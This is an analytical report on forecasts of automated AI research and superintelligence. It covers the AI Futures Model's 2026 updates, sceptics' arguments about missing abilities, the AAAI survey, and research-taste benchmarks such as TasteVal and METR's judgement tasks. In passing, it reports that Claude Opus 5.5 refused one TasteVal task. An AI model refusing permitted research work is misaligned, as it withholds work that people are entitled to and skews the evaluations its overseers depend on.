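The 32x in the third row is the median from the full AI Futures Model, and using it delays the date by only about four months. The uplift anchor is attractive mainly because people can disagree a good deal about the threshold without changing the forecast much. Present uplift affects the forecast far more, and people disagree about that too. The 4x is the average answer from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, while 1.2x is the top of the range in a METR study that METR itself thought was biased downwards. The new anchor is still an improvement, because it moves the main uncertainty from an unknown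 endpoint to present uplift, which researchers can at least measure.

The 3.5-month doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. But the second survey followed Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Lifland and colleagues worked out when a model that good would have arrived on trend, and spreading the gain over that longer period gave 3.5 months. Staff probably exaggerate how much AI helps them, but if they overstate uplift minus one by the same factor in each survey, the doubling time is still correct. Kokotajlo still used five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and to researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the pace was slower.

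The other new anchor is revenue. The leading AI developer's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on ECI, so a forecaster can extend that relationship and guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would be earning. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers. Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog also objected that competition could hold revenue down while capability rises, and that corporate pilot schemes could push it up when capability hasn't changed.

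Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave him nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. He guessed the inputs before working out the results, so the agreement is somewhat reassuring. But he made all three sets of guesses with the same picture of the future in mind, and the update concedes that the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards what they already believed.

### How the dates moved

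The title of *AI 2027* has misled people about what its forecasters expected. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. In December 2025, the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. It attributes much of the difference to lower estimates of how far AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. After that, the forecast dates moved earlier.

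| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid 2028 | mid 2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

The April change came from METR's new task set and newly tested models, as well as Kokotajlo's lower threshold. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. The model's forecast is highly sensitive to the doubling time. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, changed only that setting, to one month, and got a forecast of January 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

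In August, Kokotajlo also drew on how fast events were moving relative to the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and they later revised the estimate to about 75%.

The last row of the table is for a different and harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which must also have the judgement to direct research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August, Lifland gave the Automated Coder an even chance of arriving by January 2030. Three months later, he thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Because the second forecast is for a more advanced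 system, his views shifted by more than the two to three years between those dates.

That definition compares AI with people who have lost their AI tools. It resembles Cotra's *parity*, and a lab could meet it while its human researchers were still contributing something. The November update gives separate odds of 35–65% that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, will arrive before 2028.

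All the recent dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Until August, only some of the forecasters had been assuming this, while the project's documentation implied that they had allowed for slowdowns. In August they agreed to forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically feasible. The November update assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", though its forecasters call for a pause in the same post. If governments or companies did slow AI down, the milestones would come later and nobody would find out whether the forecast had been right.

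### The November update

The biggest reason for the November change was METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration for Anthropic's models. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

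Both inputs are uncertain, the second more than the first. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update, the acceleration could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions. At 1.1 times, there would be almost no acceleration to explain.

The forecasters turned the 1.7 into a date using a method they call filtering. The AI Futures Model runs many simulated futures, each with its own settings drawn from the forecasters' ranges. They kept only the runs with a speedup of about 1.7 in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because growth between May and November then had to be slower than in most of the runs kept by the first filter.

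Simpler methods gave later dates. Extending the recent improvement in research taste along a straight line gave July 2027, or September once the forecasters allowed for uncertainty in the parameters. Extrapolating from the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated gave late 2027, and using staff reports of how much AI increased their own productivity gave mid 2028. Neither of the last two calculations allows for automation speeding up later progress, which would bring the dates forward, but the staff reports may be too optimistic.

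The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but gave a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a probability somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected to the 80%. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in Anthropic's experimental compute. Tadepalli used a model of Greenblatt's to calculate that doubling the usual growth in experimental compute would by itself speed up progress by a factor of 1.24. A company whose researchers had become more productive would also have good reason to give them more compute. If that is what happened, AI has contributed less than a factor of 1.7, and the February date is no longer supported.

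### Missing abilities as settings in a model

The objection also affects how the model treats research taste. The AI Futures Model has one setting for how quickly AI systems' taste improves as they become more capable, and another for how much more a top researcher's taste is worth than a median researcher's. Lifland raised the second from 3.7 to 4 in August after early results from a test of research taste. In the typical run that survived the November filter, AI systems had the taste of a median researcher by September 2026. The forecasters inferred this from the speed of progress rather than observing it at Anthropic, since high taste was one way for the model to produce a speedup of 1.7. More computing power for experiments could produce some of the same speedup with no improvement in taste.

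The model has a similar setting for coding. It treats the share of coding tasks that AI can do as an S-curve with a ceiling above 100%, so AI systems eventually master every task. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, a few important tasks would always need people and the Automated Coder would never arrive. The forecasters find such a permanent remainder unrealistic. They may well be right, but their choice of ceiling rules out a permanent coding bottleneck in advance, so the data can affect only the estimate of how long other bottlenecks last. The METR forecast that gives one date for coding and taste together comes from a simplified version of this model, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

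The forecasters adjust by hand for other doubts that the equations leave out. In August, Lifland again added time for unknown mistakes and for a possible shortage of data, which the model assumes will improve in step with algorithms. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, cut the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Kokotajlo moved the model's result only one month earlier. The effect of these choices is clearest at the late end of the forecasts, where Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, while Lifland didn't reach 90% until October 2070.

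The obstacle Halstead had in mind was that companies might struggle to make AI systems careful about what they believe and reliable in pursuing what people want, even as the systems' technical skill kept growing. These weaknesses have already limited uplift, so the measured trend includes some of their effect. But if technical skill is of little use without reliability, and reliability improves more slowly than skill, uplift would grow more slowly than the trend implies.

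## The case from missing abilities

Halstead's doubt about reliability took ten percentage points off a probability. Sceptics go further and treat one missing ability as a reason to give no date at all. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI research requires some ability, such as coping with problems unlike anything in the training data.
2. Present AI systems lack that ability.
3. More of the present methods will not supply it.
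4. Nobody can say when someone will have the idea that does.

If all four are true, nobody can predict when AI research will be automated, however regular the measured curves look. But nobody can rule out that the missing idea will arrive next year, so a sceptic who expects automation to take decades needs a further reason to think the idea will come slowly.

### What a sceptic has to show

Human researchers may use an ability that research doesn't require. Chess masters rely on a feel for positions, and chess programs beat them by searching millions of positions a second. An AI company might similarly make up for its systems' poor judgement by running a huge number of experiments.

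How far that would get it depends on what "automated research" means. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the text of a July keynote by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, describes two extremes. In one, a language model suggests changes to a model's design or data, and a program tests them and keeps whatever works. Narayanan calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", an automatic search for better settings. In the other, AI systems replace the creativity of the worldwide community of AI researchers. The search requires hardly any of the abilities on sceptics' lists, while replacing the community probably requires most of them.

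It is easier to test whether present systems lack an ability, but the results go out of date quickly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' human authors firmly rejected the agents' work. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had done the work. The researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models.

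The argument depends mostly on the premise that extending present methods won't produce the missing ability. If bigger models and more training will produce it, its absence today is temporary, and the trend forecaster's date may be right. A sceptic could support the premise by showing that the ability has hardly improved over several generations of models while other scores have risen. Without that evidence, the sceptic needs to explain why the way the systems work prevents the ability from emerging.

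The best available guide to when an unknown idea will arrive is how often comparable ideas have appeared. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, dates from 2017, and the first reasoning models came out in 2024. The wait could be a few years if the missing idea is of that size, or decades if it is more like the move from hand-written rules to neural networks that learn.

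### Coping with the unfamiliar

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing AI reasoning, gave the best-known account of this gap in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", roughly how much skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. With unlimited training data, developers can train a system to any level of skill at a task they have chosen. A high score on that task is therefore weak evidence of how the system would handle tasks nobody had prepared it for, which are common in new research.

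AI companies may still be able to get the skill they need from training data. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that AI research is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and is the work AI companies have the most data on. Chollet's distinction would then matter less for AI research than for other sciences, at least until the research moved into areas the data didn't cover.

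In 2024 Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Martha Lewis tested how well language models generalise. They gave people and GPT models letter puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?", then repeated them with the alphabet in a shuffled order. People still did well, but the models' scores fell sharply. This suggests the models had learned the familiar alphabet better than the idea of a successor. However, these were early models, and the result can't show whether later training would close the gap.

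Some people who built these systems have made the same complaint. Ilya Sutskever, who cofounded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when the user points out the second. He thought the field had to return from scaling to research.

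Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, had told Patel a month earlier that coding agents were little help with a small chatbot he was writing from scratch, because they kept steering him back to the standard code they had seen. In 2026 he released Autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly changes the training code of a small model and a program scores each attempt. His earlier complaint is consistent with this project, because an agent that struggles with unusual code can still run a useful search when every attempt gets a score.

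### Planning, experience and reliability

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, argues that predicting text doesn't teach a system enough about how the world works. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed that an intelligent agent needs a world model, an internal simulator that predicts the outcome of each possible action, so that the agent can plan by comparing outcomes. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds such systems.

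LeCun has also used a mathematical argument against language models. Suppose that each fragment of text a model writes has a chance e of taking the answer irreversibly off course. An answer n fragments long is then right with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each fragment of an answer has a one in a thousand chance of introducing an error that can't be undone, an answer of 1,000 fragments is right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 fragments about once in 22,000 attempts. This implies that long chains of reasoning should almost always fail, but current models produce them routinely. The argument wrongly assumes that models can't correct their errors. If a model notices and repairs 99% of them, the rate of uncorrected errors falls to one in 100,000 fragments, and the longer answer is right 90% of the time. The argument still applies where a model can't detect its errors, which happens more often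 in judging a research direction than in writing a program with tests.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Patel in September 2025 that language models learn to mimic people and have no goal by which to judge the results of their actions. Understanding AI's *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"* makes a similar point about laboratory work, arguing that human scientists absorb patterns from their data as they run experiments, whereas today's models have no reliable way to build up that kind of implicit knowledge while they work. It suggests that fixing this may mean rethinking the transformer. The case from missing abilities needs reasons like this, which concern how the systems work and don't depend on one model's test score. But this reason doesn't settle whether AI research needs that kind of learning.

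Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has made the reliability argument the longest. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he argued that neural networks do well on inputs close to their training examples but can't be trusted on inputs far from them. He recommended combining them with symbolic AI, which uses programs that follow explicit rules.

Narayanan's group has since measured reliability separately from accuracy. An agent that scores 70% might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. A company can use the first kind of agent for the tasks that agent can do, but Narayanan considers the second kind close to useless for automation. None of the agent benchmarks his group examined distinguished between the two. In the group's tests of models that three frontier labs had released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply,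 while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

The slow rise in reliability comes closest of all the sceptics' evidence to supporting their argument, because it covers several generations of models. It is also a trend, so anyone who concludes from it that reliability will stay low is extrapolating. Present methods had been improving reliability slowly, but that doesn't show they can't make models reliable.

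### Work that nobody can score

Narayanan and his coauthor Sayash Kapoor emphasise a type of work more than any single ability. AI systems are much better at verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check quickly and reliably, because developers can train models on millions of attempts. Choosing a hypothesis, or recognising that a project has failed and needs a fresh start, can't be checked this way. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay from August 2026 on AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid progress on narrow goals such as making models faster and cheaper, but they don't think it will lead to explosive progress in general. They acknowledge that they are known for one side of this debate, and that nobody yet knows whether AI systems must be good at open-ended research to improve themselves.

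In his keynote, Narayanan called creativity "the epitome of an unverifiable task". Great discoveries often connect seemingly unrelated fields, and he thought language models were nowhere close to doing that. Drawing on Chollet, he suggested that people build ideas from a few reusable "atoms of meaning" and improve their picture of a problem as they work on it, so they are better able to solve it after a night's sleep. He called all this hypothesis.

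A month later Anthropic reported that an employee with no mathematical training had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, then still open, and left every mathematical choice to the model. The hypothesis is that certain special points of a function all lie on one line. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) recounts that Claude didn't prove this but did prove that more than 66% of the points lie on the line, up from about 42% in the best earlier result. Sceptics can reply that mathematics was always a field where results can be verified, since a computer can check a proof. That is fair, but it narrows their claim. If AI systems can have mathematical ideas that had escaped experts, the obstacle in other fields may have less to do with having ideas than with finding out which ones are good.

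Narayanan also argues that progress depends on feedback from the world. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Cotra sums up his idea with the examples of self-driving cars and travel-booking agents, which have to fail in real conditions before developers can learn how to improve them. Collecting those failures takes time, and few people want to be the test subjects. This is a strong reason to expect slow progress in medicine, where clinical trials often take more than ten years. It applies less to AI research, where most experiments run on a computer, though the largest ones still take months.

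### What counts as more of the same

All these arguments depend on what counts as a present method. A reasoning model is a language model with a lot of extra reinforcement learning, so a trend forecaster can count it as more of the same, while a sceptic can count it as the kind of new idea that scaling needed. Similarly, Marcus argued in a 2025 essay that models which write and run code to reach their answers had vindicated his case for combining neural networks with symbolic methods, while the companies that built those models saw them as ordinary product development.

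A sceptic can defend the premise that present methods will fall short by defining those methods narrowly, as training larger models on more text. But by that definition, new ideas have arrived every few years, some of them within the period the trend lines cover, so it is harder to maintain that the next one is impossible to date. If present methods include everything the labs are now trying, an idea from outside them would be hard to date. The sceptic would then have to show that none of the labs' current lines of work will succeed, and nobody has evidence for a claim that broad.

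### The AAAI survey

The most widely quoted evidence that many experts share these doubts comes from a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), which drew on a panel of 24 experienced researchers and a survey of the wider community. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses that the report identified in current systems, including long-term planning, continual learning, memory of particular events and causal reasoning. Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End* quotes Stuart Russell, a member of the panel, as saying that the vast investments in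 scaling had "always seemed to me to be misplaced".

The survey had 475 respondents. Two thirds gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Just over half were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports the result as 76% of the 475, but respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those on public perceptions of AI, and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% is of about 150 to 260 people who chose that topic.

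The sample leans heavily towards universities, where Field and colleagues also found more doubt in their interviews than at frontier labs. AAAI says that past "winters", when funding and interest dried up after too many promises, taught AI researchers to avoid speculating about the future. That habit may make them better calibrated than the labs, or slow to notice change.

The question's wording matters more than the sample. It covered all current approaches, not only language models, and concerned general intelligence, which may be harder to reach than automated AI research. It also gave no deadline. A respondent could answer "very unlikely" because they think scaling needs one more ingredient, yet expect a lab to find it within a year. The survey therefore supports the premise, as of early 2025, that more of the present methods won't be enough, but it doesn't indicate how long the missing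 idea will take to find.

Another answer suggests what respondents thought was missing. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% estimated that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system that reasoned at a human level. It is hard to say whether today's models meet that condition, for the reason Marcus's essay illustrates.

### Earlier disappointments

Sceptics also argue from history. In 1954 an IBM computer translated several dozen Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. Léon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist who led the demonstration, suggested that machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years. A forecaster of the time could have tracked the size of the dictionary, which was easy to enlarge. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel pointed out that translation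 also requires knowledge that no dictionary contained. To translate "the box was in the pen", a translator has to know that a toy box fits inside a child's playpen but not inside a writing pen. In 1966 a committee advising the US government found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most of the funding disappeared.

Expert systems went through a similar cycle in the 1980s. These programs applied rules, sometimes thousands of them, that engineers had collected from specialists. The rules were easy to count, but the programs had trouble with cases that no rule covered, and keeping the rules up to date was laborious. *AI Perception vs. Reality* (2025), the chapter of the AAAI report chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, describes a more recent example in which social scientists relied on forecasts of self-driving trucks to study new jobs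 for the drivers the trucks were expected to displace, but the trucks did not arrive on time.

In each case, people had measured, or at least admired, the part of the problem that was going well. But few of the failed forecasts extrapolated from a long record of measurements. Dostert had a single demonstration, whereas METR has seven years of data. The failures show the risk of overlooking unmeasured parts of a problem, but they are weaker evidence against trend extrapolation itself.

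Bar-Hillel meant his example to show that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible. According to Narayanan, AI translation was almost at human parity nearly a decade ago. Researchers had switched to methods that learned from enormous amounts of text, and these methods picked up the necessary common sense without anyone writing down the facts about boxes and pens. Bar-Hillel was right about the methods of his day, and he remained right for about half a century, long enough to ruin any forecast made in 1954. But his argument offered no way to predict when it would stop being true.

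### Lists and curves

Trend forecasters object to all such arguments on the grounds that anyone can list missing abilities at any time, and such a list doesn't show how fast models are improving. A list from 2023 could have included GPT-4's tendency to loop, which had mostly disappeared a year later. Gusev and Bernal Neira write that a limitation measured on one model "is evidence about that model on that date". They argue that capabilities don't become outdated in the same way, because later models add to them. They report that since 2019 newer models have overcome measured limitations within months, though they accept that the trend could stop.

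That record is impressive, but it includes only limitations that someone had measured. Developers can train against a weakness once it has a score, so they may not overcome unmeasured weaknesses as quickly.

Sceptics answer the trend forecasters by arguing that a curve shows only what its makers chose to measure. Extending the trend in chess ratings was a sound way to predict when a computer would beat the world champion, because ratings measure winning games, which is all that matters in chess. No measure covers research as completely. Toner and colleagues find that current tests drastically underrepresent "messy" tasks, which have vague instructions, depend on a lot of context or other people, and lack a clear measure of success. Tests favour clean tasks because they are easier to specify and score. When METR added judgement tasks in November 2026, models did much worse on them.

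Chan and colleagues think full automation within a few years deserves to be taken seriously, but they concede that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate. They still cite tentative extrapolations suggesting that months-long AI research projects will be automated in mid-2028.

Obstacles that nobody has listed can also appear. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that few people saw the importance of good practice environments for reinforcement learning, or of power supplies for data centres, until progress depended on them. Toner and colleagues describe a future in which AI takes over one kind of work after another, and each time researchers find that further progress needs some new contribution from people. Progress could be very fast in such a future without research ever becoming fully automated.

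The complaint about lists is much weaker once somebody tests a missing ability on successive generations of models, because progress on that ability can then be plotted. Kapoor and Narayanan plan to repeat their test of open-ended research regularly. The first two AI papers scored 2 and 1 on the reviewers' six-point scale. If the scores rise steeply over the next few generations of models, and no new idea explains the rise, it will be hard to argue that present methods can't supply the judgement those papers lacked.

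## Is research taste still missing?

In 2026 researchers began testing research taste on successive generations of models, so forecasters can now plot how it changes. Research taste consists of choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and feedback on these arrives at very different speeds. Researchers can learn within hours whether a small experiment was well designed, and a few repeat runs will usually show whether a surprising result was luck. It can take years to learn whether a problem was worth choosing, because that depends on what other people build on the answer.

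Since fast feedback makes training easier, models could become excellent at running a research project while remaining poor at deciding which project to run.

### How TasteVal works

Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to test experiment design and interpretation. Each of its eight tasks supplies a problem and a quick way to score solutions, so models don't choose their own problems. To keep coding skill out of the result, the benchmark divides the work between two agents. The model under test acts as the Researcher and describes each experiment in words. A Coder writes the program, runs it on a single H100 (an Nvidia chip used to train AI models) and reports what happened. The Researcher then decides what to try next. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model.

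The real tasks are secret so that no model can train on them, but Jaffe and Sherburn published one they had not used. The Researcher must select 500 million fragments from about 5 billion fragments of raw web text in nine languages to train a small language model. The score is the model's equally weighted average loss across the nine languages. The pool has about 1.5 billion fragments of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu, so giving each language an equal share would mean using the Zulu text more than four times. The Researcher has to decide whether this repetition helps, how strictly to filter out spam and cookie notices, and which experiments would answer these questions most efficiently.

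Twenty-four human experts did the same job under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. Every attempt, human or AI, could use up to 40 hours of chip time within 120 hours overall. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours first. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the expert baseline.

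The main measure is how much chip time a model saves:

compute multiplier = (chip hours the expert needed) / (chip hours the model needed)

The multiplier is the expert's time to reach a given score divided by the model's time to reach the same score. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach a final score and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. By this measure, using the model's judgement instead of the expert's is equivalent to using a chip that runs twice as fast. If the model's final score is lower than the expert's, the comparison uses the model's score instead. OpenAI's o1 had a multiplier of 0.07, which means that the expert would have needed an estimated three hours to match what o1 achieved in 40.

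Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03, and Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026, had one of 2.3. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there are only eight tasks and multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between them. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but comparing every model on the other seven barely changed its result. Jaffe and Sherburn have more confidence in the trend than in any one model's figure. Until December 2025, the leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every three months, with an interval of 1.7 to 5 months.

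Splitting the work between two agents doesn't seem to have held the models back. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.80 when it did both jobs itself and 0.84 when it only directed the research.

### Why final scores show no acceleration

Final scores have risen much more slowly. On a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert's best gets 1, the leading models' scores have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant acceleration.

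The two measures can diverge because experiments bring diminishing returns. A sensible idea improves the score a lot early in a run, but later researchers spend many hours on small gains. A model that ends only slightly ahead of the expert may therefore have passed the expert's final score long before the end. For example, suppose a researcher's score grows with the fifth root of chip time. Doubling the multiplier would then raise the final score by only 15%, since 2^(1/5) is about 1.15. Doubling the final score would take five doublings of the multiplier, or 15 months at the recent rate.

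If the real curves look anything like this, steady progress in final scores could have produced the acceleration in the multiplier. While models were far behind the experts, on the steep early part of the curve, the two measures would have risen together, as they did until December 2025. Once models came close to expert level, where the curve is flatter, each small gain in score would have been equivalent to many more hours of chip time. The savings in chip time would still be real, and they are the relevant input to the AI Futures Model, which treats taste as a multiplier on experiments. But their size depends on how quickly returns diminish on eight small tasks, and returns may diminish at a different rate in frontier research.

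Some parts of experimental judgement also lag behind the headline figure. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best human experts first measured how much the score varied between repeat runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it could easily mistake luck for progress. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

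In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments. This skill is useful because a researcher who can predict a result doesn't have to run the experiment. Models have closed about half the gap between a crude guess, which repeats the previous score, and the limit set by random variation. On the current trend, they won't close 90% of it until October 2030.

More thinking may help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working while its experiments ran, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its multiplier rose by an estimated 38%, though the interval included no gain, and its runs cost about 50% more. The benchmark may understate what models can do, partly because their runs cost much less than human runs. An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for an average human run.

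### Putting the result into forecasts

The AI Futures Model had to rely on judgement for how quickly research taste improves as AI systems become more capable. TasteVal provides a measurement. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, whereas Kokotajlo's August settings implied a doubling about every 8 points. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the 8 with 4.6 and ran 10,000 simulations.

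| Output of the AI Futures Model | Kokotajlo's August settings | With TasteVal's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "taste-only singularity" | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | mid 2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

In a taste-only singularity, improvements in research taste alone are enough to make each doubling of AI's contribution to research arrive sooner than the last. Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than the best people at virtually all intellectual work.

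Jaffe and Sherburn call these figures naive extrapolations rather than forecasts. The figures are based on the assumptions that a rate observed for about nine months will continue, and that it also holds in frontier research, where experiments may use far more than one chip. They are also based on the assumption that choosing problems, the untested part of taste, improves at the same rate as the rest.

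The last assumption matters a great deal in another model they tried, by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, which describes when AI could keep speeding up its own progress without outside help. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, TasteVal's rate is fast enough for this over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the value of better researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the rate is fast enough only in the upper half of that range, and nowhere in it once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. A lab that still needed many people to choose its problems could therefore fall short of self-sustaining progress even with excellent automated experimenters.

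Opus 5.5's score is also some direct evidence for the November update's inference that AI systems had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026, but only for experimental judgement on small problems.

### Anthropic's next-step test

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, includes a test based on real work. Anthropic took sessions from January to March in which its researchers had used Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher sent the work off course for a while. It then showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

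Across 129 such moments, Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. At that sample size, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Neither percentage shows that a model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly. If a researcher and a model each chose badly one time in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, the model would win about 80% of these comparisons without having better judgement. People and models probably find some of the same situations hard, which would lower that figure, but nobody knows by how much. Anthropic says that this is not a like-for-like comparison and uses the human choices as a fixed baseline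 for comparing models with each other.

Using the same moments for every model makes the trend more informative than the percentages, but the judge could still distort it. The judge could see that the researcher's choice had led to a detour, but nobody carried out the model's suggestion, so the judge couldn't see any problems it would have caused. The judge and the models were also all versions of Claude and may share ideas about what a good next step looks like. If newer models are more like the judge, part of the rise from 51% to 64% could come from that resemblance. Running both suggestions would remove much of this doubt but would be far more expensive.

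Every decision in the test came partway through an investigation that a researcher had already chosen to start, so the test covers experiment design and interpretation. Elsewhere in the same piece, Anthropic says large gaps remain when Claude has to choose the goals.

### METR's judgement tasks

METR has tried to test judgement on work that no program can score. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the title of METR's November 2026 update that capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. This task comes closer to choosing a problem than anything in TasteVal, because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring.

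According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar is a minimum standard, since an evaluation can be competent without being one that a researcher would want to run. The number of useful evaluations would also stay at zero until a model produced the first one, no matter how much its attempts had improved.

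A sceptic can therefore cite the zero, and a trend forecaster can cite the better grade. The grade is evidence of improvement, but two verbal ratings a year apart are too few for fitting a curve, and they don't show how far "borderline" is from useful.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. AI researchers also have to judge arguments that no quick experiment can settle, such as whether a line of work is likely to produce useful results. METR (2026) had already included a dataset of rated conceptual arguments among the five tasks it used in September to assess whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. The standard in such tests has to come from people's ratings, so a model can lose marks for disagreeing with the raters as well as for being wrong. Where the raters disagree with each other, it may be hard to tell which has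 happened.

### One more ability, or a different one

Anthropic argues that taste "might be just another AI capability" that models fail at initially and later become good at. It compares taste to explaining why a joke is funny or working out what another person believes, which AI systems also had to learn. If the comparison holds, forecasters can extrapolate progress in taste as they would for any other capability.

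The alternative is that models are improving only at the kinds of judgement that get fast feedback, and that people will still have to choose the problems. If so, progress should be slower on tasks without that feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn ran a partial test of this by making versions of four of their tasks that hid the score and the method for calculating it. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The newer model's multiplier was therefore about nine times the older one's without the score, compared with eight times with it.

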